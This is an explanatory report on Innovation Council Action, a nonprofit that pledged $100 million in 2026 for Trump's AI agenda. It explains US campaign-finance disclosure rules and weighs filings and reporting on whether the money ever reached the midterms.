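# Innovation Council Action and its promised $100 million for Trump's AI agenda

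## How can a US political nonprofit spend money, and what must it disclose?

Innovation Council Action is a US political nonprofit that promotes President Donald Trump's artificial intelligence agenda. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $100 million on that year's midterms, the congressional elections of November 3 and the primaries before them. In June an article in Transformer, *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, reported no trace of election spending by the group. The group does not have to publish its donors, and its accounts for 2026 are not due until 2027, so the main evidence of whether it has kept its promise comes from public filings. How much those filings can prove depends on which kinds of spending anyone has to report.

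### The legal forms

The group is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt organisation named after a section of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, requires a 501(c)(4) to work primarily for "social welfare", meaning the good of a community rather than the profit of its members. Lobbying for laws counts as social welfare, so it can be the organisation's main activity. Campaigning for or against candidates does not count, but the organisation may do some of it.

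A political action committee, or PAC, raises and spends money on elections. It registers with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that receives and publishes reports of federal election money. It must report to the FEC all the money it receives and spends, using Form 3X, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Navigating 2026 Compliance* (2026). An ordinary PAC may give limited amounts to candidates. A super PAC may not give to candidates, but it can accept contributions of any size, including from companies and unions. Super PACs began in 2010, after a federal appeals court ruled that the government cannot cap contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy*.

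The FEC defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate or party. A 501(c)(4) can make independent expenditures too.

Dark money is election spending by organisations that do not disclose where the money came from, as the watchdog Campaign Legal Center uses the term in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours stricter disclosure, counts at least $1.9 billion of it in federal races in the 2024 cycle. Much of the appeal of a 501(c)(4) is that it can spend on elections without naming its donors. An organisation that works mainly on elections falls under section 527 of the tax code instead and has to name them.

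### How much campaigning is too much

Nobody can say exactly how much campaigning a 501(c)(4) may do. The statute requires it to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but a 1959 Treasury regulation treats an organisation as meeting that requirement if it operates "primarily" for social welfare. From this, the IRS concluded in 1981 that a 501(c)(4) may campaign so long as its primary activity is something else. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced this history in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

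No regulation or ruling defines "primary". In 2015 the IRS commissioner put the limit at 49 percent of an organisation's spending. In the Freedom Path case, the agency argued for a limit well below 49 percent but refused to name a figure. In September 2025 the court held the existing standard unconstitutionally vague and found that neither side had offered an acceptable replacement. The IRS cannot easily clarify the standard because for a decade Congress has included a clause in its spending laws that bars the agency from issuing new general guidance on the question.

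The law firm Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* notes that the ruling applies only to Freedom Path, the organisation that sued. It reports that interpretations of the limit range from 30 to 50 percent of total activity. At a hearing in May 2026, the government was still asking the court not to set a bright-line rule, according to Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al* (2026).

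A 501(c)(4) that spent $100 million of its own money on campaigning would need a total budget of more than $204 million to stay under 49 percent, the loosest reading of the limit, and more than $333 million to stay under 30 percent. Donors can avoid the limit by giving directly to a super PAC, but then their names become public.

The IRS also defines campaigning much more broadly than the FEC's reporting rules do. An ad that openly urges a vote for or against a candidate always counts. For other ads, the IRS weighs factors such as whether the ad names a candidate, runs during a campaign, targets the voters in a particular race or belongs to a longer series on the same issue. An online video released in October that praises a senator's stand on AI might therefore count toward a nonprofit's limit on campaigning but never appear in an FEC filing.

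### What a nonprofit must report to the FEC

Two kinds of spending oblige a nonprofit to report to the FEC under its own name. One is the independent expenditure. The thresholds are low, as the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* sets them out:

- A nonprofit that spends more than $250 on a given election in a calendar year files a quarterly report.
- Up to and including the 20th day before an election, it must also report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours.
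- After that day, and until 24 hours before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

For the 2026 general election, the stricter rule began on October 15. The filing deadline is counted from when the ad reaches the public, regardless of when the nonprofit pays for it. The nonprofit adds up its spending separately for each election and each office. It could therefore spend $9,000 in each of 100 House races without filing any 48-hour reports, though it would still have to disclose the $900,000 in its quarterly reports.

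The other kind is the electioneering communication, a television or radio ad that names a federal candidate but need not urge a vote. The FEC's *Electioneering communications periods* limits the term to ads that reach the candidate's own electorate within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. For the 2026 general election, that period is September 4 to November 3. A nonprofit that spends more than $10,000 on such ads in a year must file a notice, Form 9, within 24 hours of the broadcast. Ads that run only online are not covered.

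The FEC's *Electioneering communications* uses a hypothetical example to show how donors are disclosed on Form 9. A company runs a $15,000 radio ad about a senator with money that a friend of its president gave for that purpose, so the company lists the friend by name. In a real case, a 501(c)(4) called Conservatives Network spent more than $600,000 on an ad supporting Eric Schmitt in Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary and then went dormant. The source of that money is still unknown, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026). The centre has filed a complaint arguing that the organisation should have registered as a political committee.

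### Following $1 million

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) on October 1, 2026, and the nonprofit spends all of it on October 5. The table covers five ways it could spend the money, assuming its fiscal year is the calendar year.

| Route | Record | Who files it | When | Donor's name public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad urging a vote for a House candidate | 48-hour report, then quarterly report (both Form 5) | The nonprofit | October 7, 2026; January 31, 2027 | Not in the first; in the second only if the gift was for political purposes |
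| Gift to a super PAC | Regular committee report (Form 3X) | The super PAC | October 22 or December 3, 2026 | No; the nonprofit appears as the donor |
| Issue ad that names no candidate | Annual tax return (Form 990), within totals | The nonprofit | Mid-May 2027, or mid-November with an extension | No |
| Grant to another nonprofit | Form 990, as a grant | The nonprofit | As above | No |
| Payments to influencers for posts that do not urge a vote | Form 990, within totals | The nonprofit | As above | No |

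The House ad is disclosed in the most detail. Within two days anyone can look up whom the nonprofit paid, how much, and which candidate the ad supported. But the nonprofit might not have to name the donor. In 2018 a federal court threw out a rule that required nonprofits to name only those who gave for a particular reported ad, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2020. The FEC (2018) now tells nonprofits to name everyone who gave more than $200 in the year for the purpose of influencing federal elections, but lets them leave donors out of the 24- and 48-hour reports. Under this guidance, the nonprofit must name the donor of the $1 million if the money was given for election work, but not if it was general support. The name would be due in the quarterly report, almost three months after the vote.

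When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the duty to report the gift falls on the super PAC. If the super PAC files quarterly and spent money on the general election in the first two weeks of October, it must report the gift by October 22. If it spent nothing then, it can include the gift in its post-election report. Either way, the public sees the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. Groups in both parties routinely use this arrangement. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting* found that House Majority PAC, a super PAC that backs Democrats, had taken $21.7 million since January 2025 from House Majority Forward, its affiliated dark money group, or about 18 percent of all it had received.

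An issue ad might tell viewers that America must win the AI race, or ask them to call Congress about a bill. The nonprofit doesn't have to report the ad to the FEC, however much it costs, because it names no candidate. Genuine issue advocacy also helps the nonprofit keep its tax-exempt status, because it counts towards the non-electoral work that must remain its primary activity.

A grant to another nonprofit adds a step between the donor and what the money buys. If the second nonprofit runs an ad urging a vote for or against a candidate, it files a Form 5 with the FEC. That form might name the first nonprofit as a contributor, but it would not name the first nonprofit's donor. If the second nonprofit runs issue ads, neither group files anything with the FEC.

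The rules are least settled for influencers. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that the FEC had declined to impose new requirements on people who take a fee to post political content on their own accounts, except for posts that someone pays the platform to promote. In October 2025, Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asked the agency to require paid influencer posts to carry a notice of who paid. Even without that requirement, a nonprofit's payment to an influencer to urge a vote for a candidate still seems to count as an independent expenditure, since the definition does not depend on the medium. The nonprofit would therefore have to report the payment to the FEC on Form 5, but few people would know to look for the report without a notice on the post.

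Spending through three of the five routes is disclosed only on Form 990. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, the form is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, which is May 15 for an organisation on the calendar year, and any organisation that asks gets an automatic six-month extension. A nonprofit whose accounting year ends on June 30 would have until November 2027 to report its spending of October 2026, or until May 2028 with the extension. The public version of the return does not identify donors.

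### What a search of federal records would catch

A search of the FEC's database under a nonprofit's name should turn up its independent expenditures, its broadcast ads that name candidates shortly before an election, and its gifts to federal PACs and super PACs. By early December 2026, such a search covers nearly everything that could have affected the midterms. The FEC requires every committee to file a post-election report, which for 2026 covered activity through November 23 and was due on December 3. A super PAC set up late in the campaign gets no extra time, because a committee's first report must cover all its earlier activity.

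The same search would miss issue ads, grants to other nonprofits and most paid posts, of any size. It would also miss money that reached a super PAC through a second nonprofit, because the super PAC would list only the second nonprofit. Spending on state elections, where much of the fight over AI regulation is happening, appears in each state's records. Other records partly fill some of these gaps. Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports, and Meta and Google publish records of political ads on their platforms, which Transformer also searched.

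A nonprofit may also have failed to file a report it owed. The FEC needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and has had too few for more than 19 months (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). More than 300 enforcement matters have piled up, though staff still process and publish reports. An organisation willing to break the rules has had little to fear in the short run. Hiding a gift to a super PAC would be harder than hiding an ad, because the super PAC would also have to falsify its own report.

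An empty result is therefore good evidence that a nonprofit did not openly campaign in federal races or fund a federal committee in its own name, but no evidence of whether it has raised $100 million or spent it on something else.

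## What did the group promise in March 2026, and why was it created?

Most accounts trace Innovation Council Action to a dispute over the political spending of another group, Leading the Future. Silicon Valley investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025, and it is now the largest industry-backed super PAC network favouring light regulation of AI. Its backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that they were putting $100 million toward politicians friendly to AI and meant to support both Democrats and Republicans.

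In October NBC News reported that this had displeased the White House. An unnamed White House official told NBC that an organisation run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the blessing of Trump or his team, and that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". Leading the Future is run by Zac Moffatt, a Republican operative, and Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate. The group had also launched without consulting the White House, and its money might help Democrats win back Congress. AlterNet's summary of the story, *'On the wrong side'*, describes Trump as personally angry, but the warning to donors came from the official.

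The two sides hardly differed on policy. Leading the Future's views on regulation were close to those of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Its new nonprofit arm, Build American AI, was about to campaign for federal rules on AI in place of differing state ones. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) pointed out that Trump held the same position. The group's donors had also backed Trump. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, a month before the NBC report, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, had given millions to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024. The White House complained that some of the same people were now paying to elect Democrats.

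It is doubtful that this had hurt Republicans much by the following spring. By mid-March 2026 Leading the Future had spent about $2.9 million supporting Republicans and $2.5 million supporting Democrats. Popular Information noted that the Democrats were running in Illinois districts that a Republican was unlikely to win. Leading the Future had also pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its standing with the White House.

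Transformer wrote in June 2026 that the group "was seen as a solution" to the quarrel, and Popular Information wrote that it was meant to placate Trump's irritated allies. Neither named anyone who had said so, and Sacks and the group's leader, Taylor Budowich, did not mention Leading the Future in their launch statements.

The New York Times traced the project to conversations between Sacks and Budowich in the summer of 2025, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump's AI Agenda* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of the launch coverage. Leading the Future launched only in late August, so the two men may have been discussing their own organisation before that launch gave the White House any cause for resentment. The quarrel therefore explains why Trump's circle would welcome the group better than it explains where the idea came from.

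### The launch and its wording

Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg News, in *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*, that the group incorporated in Utah in 2025. A separate committee, Innovation Council PAC, registered with the FEC that October. The group started raising money late in the year and opened an office in Washington. It went public on Sunday, March 29, 2026, through stories in Axios, the New York Times and Fox News.

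Budowich's statement to Fox News began with China. He said "the cavalry is coming" to back up policymakers who stood with Trump, and ended with a threat to "hold accountable the ones who don't". The full statement, which Macias (2026) printed in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, mentions neither a sum of money nor an election. Sacks's endorsement is just as general. He said the group "will play a critical role in advancing the innovation agenda" of Trump and the administration, and that "we welcome its support", without saying whether "we" meant the administration.

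All the coverage mentions $100 million, but reporters differed on what the money was for. Axios (2026) described an operation "jumping into this year's midterms" with a plan to spend more than $100 million, and Macias used almost the same words. The New York Times, as quoted by Currier (2026) in *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms*, reported that the group said it would spend at least $100 million "on its activities" in 2026. That wording is the closest thing to the promise itself, since the Times attributed it to the group. It is also broader than the usual shorthand of $100 million for the midterms, because activities can include lobbying, issue ads, events and salaries.

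| Part of the plan | What the launch coverage reported | Whose claim it was |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | At least $100 million in 2026, on the group's activities | The group's, as the Times reported it |
| Advocacy | A major push for new White House guidelines against state AI laws | The Times's description |
| Allies and critics | Support for policymakers who stand with Trump, and accountability for those who don't | Budowich's, in a statement |
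| Scorecard | Ratings of lawmakers, to help decide whom to support or oppose | A description by Macias and Birnbaum, with no quotation from the group |
| Super PAC | "Likely" to follow, as part of the $100 million | The Times's expectation |

The broader wording also fits the tax rules better, since a 501(c)(4), unlike a super PAC that donors fund directly, cannot spend its whole budget on campaigning.

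The super PAC was therefore an important part of the plan, but also the least definite. The Times wrote that the group was "likely to start" one. Hoodline restated this more strongly, writing that the group expected to start one. None of the March coverage gives the super PAC a name, a date or a budget.

More is known about the scorecard, though accounts disagree about how far along it was. Macias, crediting Axios, reported on launch day that the group had developed a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their alignment with Trump's AI agenda. A day later, Birnbaum wrote that the group was still compiling its scorecards. In mid-April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* still listed using a scorecard among the group's plans. Hoodline, again citing the Times, reported that the group would use questionnaires to score members of Congress. Nobody reported what the questions were,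 which votes would count or what score would earn a candidate money. Ratings of sitting lawmakers would leave out challengers who had never held office, unless the group sent them questionnaires too.

The group differed most from Leading the Future in judging candidates by their support for Trump's AI agenda. Leading the Future's leaders said in April that they judged candidates on their commitment to a national regulatory framework for AI. A Democrat can meet that standard fairly easily, but few would want to be seen supporting Trump's agenda, even though it might involve the same policies. Popular Information described Innovation Council Action as dedicated to Republican candidates, which is a reasonable inference, though neither Budowich nor Sacks ruled out Democrats in their statements.

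### Had the group raised the money?

Reports from the launch said the group intended to spend $100 million, but none showed that it had the money. They established only that fundraising had begun some months earlier, and none gave a running total. According to Birnbaum, Budowich said he did not plan to name contributors.

Some coverage used language that suggested the group already had the money. Hoodline put "war chest" in its headline, and Transformer later used the phrase too, but qualified it with "claimed". Popular Information went furthest, writing that the AI industry had chosen Budowich for the job and that he had received "a boatload of AI cash". The same article acknowledged that there was no information about the group's donors, so it had no visible basis for saying how much money there was or that it came from AI companies.

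Leading the Future had also claimed $100 million, saying it had already raised that much, and outsiders could compare its claim with filings because its super PACs must report their receipts. They could not do the same for Innovation Council Action. Innovation Council PAC did have to report, and it had raised nothing by April 30, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, but its figures don't show how much money the nonprofit itself had.

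### Trump's AI agenda in March 2026

The group promised to promote the administration's own AI agenda. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the three parts of the White House's AI Action Plan as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. The launch coverage presented these as three more concrete aims: overriding state AI laws, building data centres faster and beating China.

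Trump wanted a single federal framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state rules. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order meant to help quash state AI safety laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called preemption, but Republican attempts to do that for AI had already failed. In March 2026, the White House issued new policy guidelines that sought to block state AI laws. The Times named only one specific use for the $100 million, a campaign for those guidelines.

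This explains why an organisation with such an agenda would be interested in congressional elections. It also had a model in Fairshake, a PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $200 million on the 2024 elections. A major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, followed. An article on the office website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes the AI companies' spending as the same strategy.

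But Fairshake supported candidates of both parties, as Leading the Future does. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, more than the Republicans have, so a law overriding state AI rules would almost certainly need some Democratic support. A group that rewards only Trump's allies can keep Republicans voting for his agenda but has little to offer Democrats, so in this respect the White House hurt its own policy by quarreling with Leading the Future.

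The second aim concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Trump had supported initiatives to speed up their construction. The third, competition with China, was more a reason for the other two than a separate policy, because if the United States is in a race, state rules and slow building permits both delay it. Budowich said that America would win the race "period". Leading the Future's leaders also cited the race with China when they argued for rapid development and light regulation.

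### The removed web pages

The group's public website gave little sense of how it would argue for any of this. At the end of March, Popular Information found a bare site filled with material from the Trump White House. It also found that Bing had indexed further pages created by the group, since taken offline. Those pages described worries about AI taking jobs, data centres' energy use and AI safety as "hoaxes".

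Popular Information did not report who wrote the pages, how long they were online or why they came down. They may have been drafts that the group never meant to publish, but they are better evidence of how it thought about its opponents than the launch statements, which don't address objections to AI.

They also show why this agenda could be hard to take to voters. On March 30, the day after the launch, Quinnipiac released a poll in which more than half of Americans thought AI would likely do more harm than good. Two weeks later, advocacy organisations urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing public worries including threats to jobs and harms to children. Opponents could easily attack a candidate who accepted help from a group that called such worries hoaxes.

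## What did Transformer find in June 2026?

On June 17, 2026, eleven weeks after the launch, Transformer published an article by Veronica Irwin on what had happened to the $100 million. By then, five other super PACs with an interest in AI had spent more than $44 million on the midterms. Irwin searched federal and state records for spending by Innovation Council Action and found none. She also found that one of the group's directors had filed to dissolve it and withdrawn the filing within minutes, and that the next day he had moved to close a PAC with almost the same name.

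Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to building AI that would radically reshape it, and that such AI could pose risks to society as a whole. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The editorial standards say that funders neither choose nor review stories. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is also on the Tarbell Center's leadership team, according to Transformer's About page.

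Transformer's main findings are names, dates and amounts that anyone can look up in public filings, and the group did not dispute any of them in its reply. The publication was unlikely to sympathize with a group whose removed web pages called worries about AI safety a hoax, and the article calls the group's video a "flop".

### The 11-minute dissolution

On April 29, a month after the launch, Charles Gantt filed to dissolve the nonprofit, then filed again eleven minutes later to revoke the dissolution. Gantt was an officer and director of the group and the treasurer of MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC that Budowich founded and used to direct.

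The article does not name the state where this happened. It was probably Utah, where the group incorporated and where Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, later found its company filings. If so, the first filing would have barred the group from running a campaign, because the Utah Code allows a dissolved nonprofit to do only what is needed to wind itself up, such as collecting what it owns, paying its debts and passing on the rest.

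The second filing revoked the dissolution. A Utah nonprofit has 120 days to do this, and may then carry on "as if dissolution had never occurred". The state's standard form, the Utah Division of Corporations & Commercial Code's *Revocation of Dissolution (Corporation)* (2023), fits on a page and costs $59 to file. The nonprofit attaches a copy of the dissolution papers and gives the date it authorised the revocation.

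The speed of the reversal suggests that a clerical error is the most likely explanation. Utah generally requires a nonprofit to authorise a revocation in the same way as it authorised the dissolution, so if both filings reflected real decisions, the directors decided to close the group and then changed their minds within minutes. Gantt probably filed for the wrong entity, because he was about to close a PAC called Innovation Council, and the nonprofit is called Innovation Council Action. This is a guess, since the group did not mention the dissolution in the reply that Transformer printed.

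A less innocent possibility is that someone decided to shut the group down and a phone call stopped it. That would suggest a quarrel or a change of plan, but it wouldn't show how much money the group had. Either way, the group was still operating in November.

### The empty PAC

On April 30, Gantt filed to terminate Innovation Council PAC, of which he was treasurer. The PAC dated from October 2025. Budowich had left his White House post the month before, according to Popular Information. Transformer's campaign finance tracker lists the PAC as a super PAC with the FEC number C00922815. It shows that the PAC had raised and spent nothing by April 30, held no money on that date, and had made no independent expenditures as of May 10. The PAC was still defunct when Irwin checked the FEC's records in June.

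Closing a committee that never had any money is routine. According to the FEC's *Terminating a committee*, a committee may close once it has stopped raising and spending money and does not intend to start again. It must account for any money it has not yet reported and say what will happen to anything left over. It cannot close while it is involved in an audit, a lawsuit or an enforcement case. A committee can file its closing report at any time, according to the FEC's *Termination report*.

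In Truthout's *Zombie super PACs face termination*, published some years ago, Lee Goodman, then the FEC's chairman, said that disbanding a committee was simple and urged the leaders of inactive ones to do it formally. A committee that stays open has to keep filing reports even when it has nothing to report, so a careful treasurer would close an unused PAC whether or not its associated nonprofit had $100 million.

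A committee can close only if it no longer intends to raise or spend money, so by filing to close this one, Gantt was in effect telling the FEC that nobody planned to use it. It was not going to be the super PAC that the New York Times had expected in March. The group could still have started another, since registering a committee takes little more than a form.

The timing of the closure is harder to explain. Gantt already had a super PAC with the right name and website, which the group could have used if it had been about to spend heavily on elections. Its leaders may have preferred a new committee under another name, or a treasurer without a seat on the nonprofit's board. But seven weeks later, Irwin reported no replacement. The closure is therefore modest evidence that no super PAC was imminent in the spring, and little evidence either way about the autumn.

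The PAC's empty accounts are also weak evidence about the group's fundraising, although the two overlapped for some months. Donors may have given to the nonprofit to stay anonymous, they may not have been asked to give to the PAC, or there may have been few donors.

### No recorded spending

Most importantly, Irwin found no record of the group spending money on the midterms. She found no campaign ads reported by the group to the FEC, no donations from it to federal PACs, and no ads on Meta or Google. She also checked state records. Because of reporting deadlines, some of the records she searched did not extend to the day of publication.

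| Kind of spending | What Transformer found | How recent the records were on June 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own ads urging a vote in federal races | None | Within about two days for $10,000 or more; to March 31 for smaller sums |
| Gifts to federal PACs and super PACs | None | To March 31 for many committees that report quarterly; to April 30 for those that report monthly |
| State election spending | None, "as far as we can tell" | Different in each state; the article does not list the states searched |
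| Ads on Meta and Google | None | Nearly current |

The search was unlikely to have missed ads bought by the group itself. If the group had bought even a modest television campaign for a congressional candidate in May, the FEC would have had a report within days.

The search for gifts had a large gap. A super PAC that reports quarterly had until July 15 to disclose a gift received in April, May or June, unless its activity in a primary required an earlier report. The group launched on March 29, so for some super PACs, the records Irwin could see ended two days after the launch. A super PAC could legally have received a large gift in May and not yet disclosed it. Transformer's later search, which Hashim reported in November, covered most of that gap and also found no gifts.

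Spending by other AI groups appeared in the same federal records that contained nothing from Innovation Council Action. By June 17, Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million in the primaries. Public First, a rival network that favours AI safeguards and gets part of its money from the AI company Anthropic, had spent more than $13 million.

Irwin found it strange that the group had sat out the primaries, though she acknowledged that it might be waiting to help whichever Republicans were on the ballot in November. Waiting would make sense if the group only wanted to elect Republicans, but it had also threatened to hold accountable policymakers who did not stand with Trump. A primary is the natural place to punish a Republican for breaking with Trump on AI, because another Republican can win the seat. In November the main alternative is usually a Democrat. Texas, Illinois and some other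 states voted earlier in March, before the group went public, but it sat out many later primaries.

### The video with 15 views

The group had an active X account, which had recently posted several positive news stories about AI and footage from *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. In late April the group also released a YouTube video praising American AI companies' achievements, with a clip of Trump. The video had 15 views when Irwin's article came out about seven weeks later.

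The view count is the most memorable detail in the article and probably the least useful. A rich organisation can easily post a video that nobody watches, so the count does not show how much money the group has. The group may also have made the video for another audience, such as its followers on X or people it met in Washington, and the article gives viewing figures for only one site.

The low view count fits with another finding, the absence of ads on Google, which owns YouTube. Even a few hundred dollars of YouTube promotion would normally have bought more than 15 views, so the group had almost certainly not paid to promote the video there. At most, this means the group was not trying very hard to reach the public through YouTube in its first months.

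### The group's reply

Transformer asked the group about the apparent end of the PAC. A spokesperson answered that reporting on the group's "spending and structure remains accurate" and "was never tied to the PAC in question". The spokesperson attributed the story to the "wishful thinking" of people who had failed to interest "more reputable publications" in it. Transformer wrote that nobody had tipped it off and that it had checked the FEC's website out of curiosity.

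The spokesperson was right that the $100 million plan had not depended on Innovation Council PAC, so the PAC's closure did not mean the money had vanished. In their reports of the launch, Macias attributed the plan to Innovation Council Action, and Birnbaum to the "Innovation Council" led by Budowich. Neither said the money would go to Innovation Council PAC. The Times wrote about a super PAC that the group was likely to start, so it probably did not mean Innovation Council PAC, which had existed since October.

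But the PAC had ties to the group. Its earlier FEC filings listed its website as InnovationCouncil.com, which is also the nonprofit's web address. Gantt was the PAC's treasurer and a director of the nonprofit, and he filed papers for both within two days of each other.

The shared officer alone would be weak evidence, because professional treasurers often keep the books for many committees, and Gantt's job at MAGA Inc. does not make MAGA Inc. part of Innovation Council Action. The website is stronger evidence, because a PAC has no reason to send the public to an unrelated organisation's site. Together, the website and the name make it very likely that the same people set up the PAC as a companion to the nonprofit and then decided not to use it. The spokesperson did not deny this. The phrase "never tied to the PAC" referred to the reporting about the group, although a hurried reader could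 take it to mean that the two organisations were unconnected.

The other half of the reply cannot be tested. The March coverage described what the group intended to spend, so calling it accurate in June only repeated that intention. The spokesperson did not say how much the group had raised, what it had spent or when a super PAC might appear. The group could easily have shown that the money existed by naming one project and its cost, which would have answered much of the article without revealing a donor. It had no duty to do so, and many political organisations keep their plans private.

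### How much the findings prove together

The main evidence is the absence of reported campaign ads, which shows that the group had not openly entered the federal races in its own name by mid-June, except perhaps with sums too small to matter. The PAC's closure is weaker evidence, though it did remove the most convenient way to spend on elections just when the group was supposed to be preparing for them. The dissolution and the video are the strangest details but somewhat weaker evidence still.

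The group could have been spending heavily on something else, since it had described the $100 million as money for its activities in general. Spread evenly from the launch to the end of the year, $100 million comes to about $2.5 million a week, or close to $29 million by the day of Irwin's article. Political groups save much of their money for the autumn, so an even pace was unlikely. But even a fraction of that sum would be hard to hide if it went on persuading the public, because people see issue ads on television and reporters write about them, whether or not the FEC has any record of them. If the group was already spending large sums in June, the money had most likely gone to grants, polling, salaries and consultants' fees, which attract far less notice.

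Transformer later overstated its finding. In November, Hashim wrote that, as the publication had previously reported, the $100 million "never materialized". Irwin had written only that she could find no record of election spending, and had noted that the group did not yet have to publish its accounts. Her findings support the claim that the group had not visibly begun the election campaign it had advertised, but they don't establish whether it lacked the money or was holding it back.

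## Did the $100 million reach the midterms, and if not, why?

Innovation Council Action's promised $100 million apparently did not reach the midterms, at least not in any form that someone had to report to the FEC. On November 6, three days after the election, Hashim still could not find a record of the group giving money to another PAC, and nobody appears to have reported such a donation since. The group has not explained what happened, so any explanation has to rest on filings, what other AI groups did and the politics of the autumn. The most likely explanation is that the group never raised close to $100 million.

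### The record from June to December

In June it was still plausible that the group was saving its money. By the autumn that was unlikely, because the FEC's deadlines would have required many filings before Election Day for a late campaign of ads urging a vote.

Hashim mentioned a search for gifts but did not say whether he had also looked again for the group's own ads. Molly White, a writer, runs a tracker of election spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. On Election Day she counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). The next morning she went through the twelve competitive races with AI or crypto money that already had a winner (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Her list included a Kansas race in which AI groups had spent only $81,000, but it did not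 mention Innovation Council Action. Her tracker follows committees, so it could have missed ads that a nonprofit bought in its own name, but reporters covering a close race would still have found a large ad campaign there hard to miss.

Gifts to super PACs take longer to become public. When Hashim searched, the super PACs' reports ran to October 14 at the latest, and some stopped at September 30. A gift that the group made in the last weeks of the campaign could have gone undisclosed until the post-election reports, which the FEC required by December 3. One obvious recipient would have been MAGA Inc., whose treasurer, Charles Gantt, was a director of the group in the spring. No news story appears to have described such a gift by December 5, but that was only two days after the filing deadline.

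A late gift would not change this account of the campaign much. A super PAC that spent the money on ads had to report them within a day or two, and money that arrived in late October and went unspent did not help any candidate. State elections are a bigger gap in the evidence, because Transformer checked only some state records in June and nobody seems to have published a later search.

### How the other AI groups compare

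If the group had put $100 million into congressional races, it would have outspent all the AI super PACs in White's count combined.

The two main AI networks appear often in the same records. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced their money through FEC filings for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and published the totals the day before the election. White's *Tech Influence Watch* had spending figures for individual super PACs in September. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported WIRED's estimate of what Leading the Future spent on the general election.

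| Group | Money raised | Election spending by June 17 | Later election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million by November 2 | More than $22 million | $28 million by September through its two main super PACs; about $10 million on the general election by November 5 |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | $40 million from Anthropic by November 2, plus other gifts | More than $13 million | $15.5 million by September through its super PAC for Democratic candidates alone |
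| Innovation Council Action | Not public | None found | None found by November 6 |

The figures for Leading the Future suggest it spent a little under $40 million on races in all, or less if part of the September total was already for the general election. The figures come from different dates and different committees, so they can't be combined into an exact account of its spending. Meta also funds super PACs, but these work mainly in state races and are largely missing from federal totals.

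Leading the Future had made much the same claim as Innovation Council Action, and the filings confirmed it. Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Public First Action is the closer comparison because it is also a 501(c)(4) and can keep its donors private, but the amount, date and recipient of its gifts to super PACs are public. Koltai found that it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC, which works with both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its own donations must not go to elections. If Public First Action kept to that condition, the $24.3 million came from other donors,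 whose names the public may not know. Innovation Council Action could also have hidden its donors, but it could not lawfully have hidden gifts to super PACs.

### Was the group saving its money for November?

Transformer raised this possibility in June, when it was a reasonable guess. It also predicted that reports of ads or gifts would begin to appear in September or October. None are known to have appeared.

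With $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million it promised, Innovation Council Action would probably have been the biggest AI spender of the general election. According to Stan, the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. White put the figure at $4.1 million the day before.

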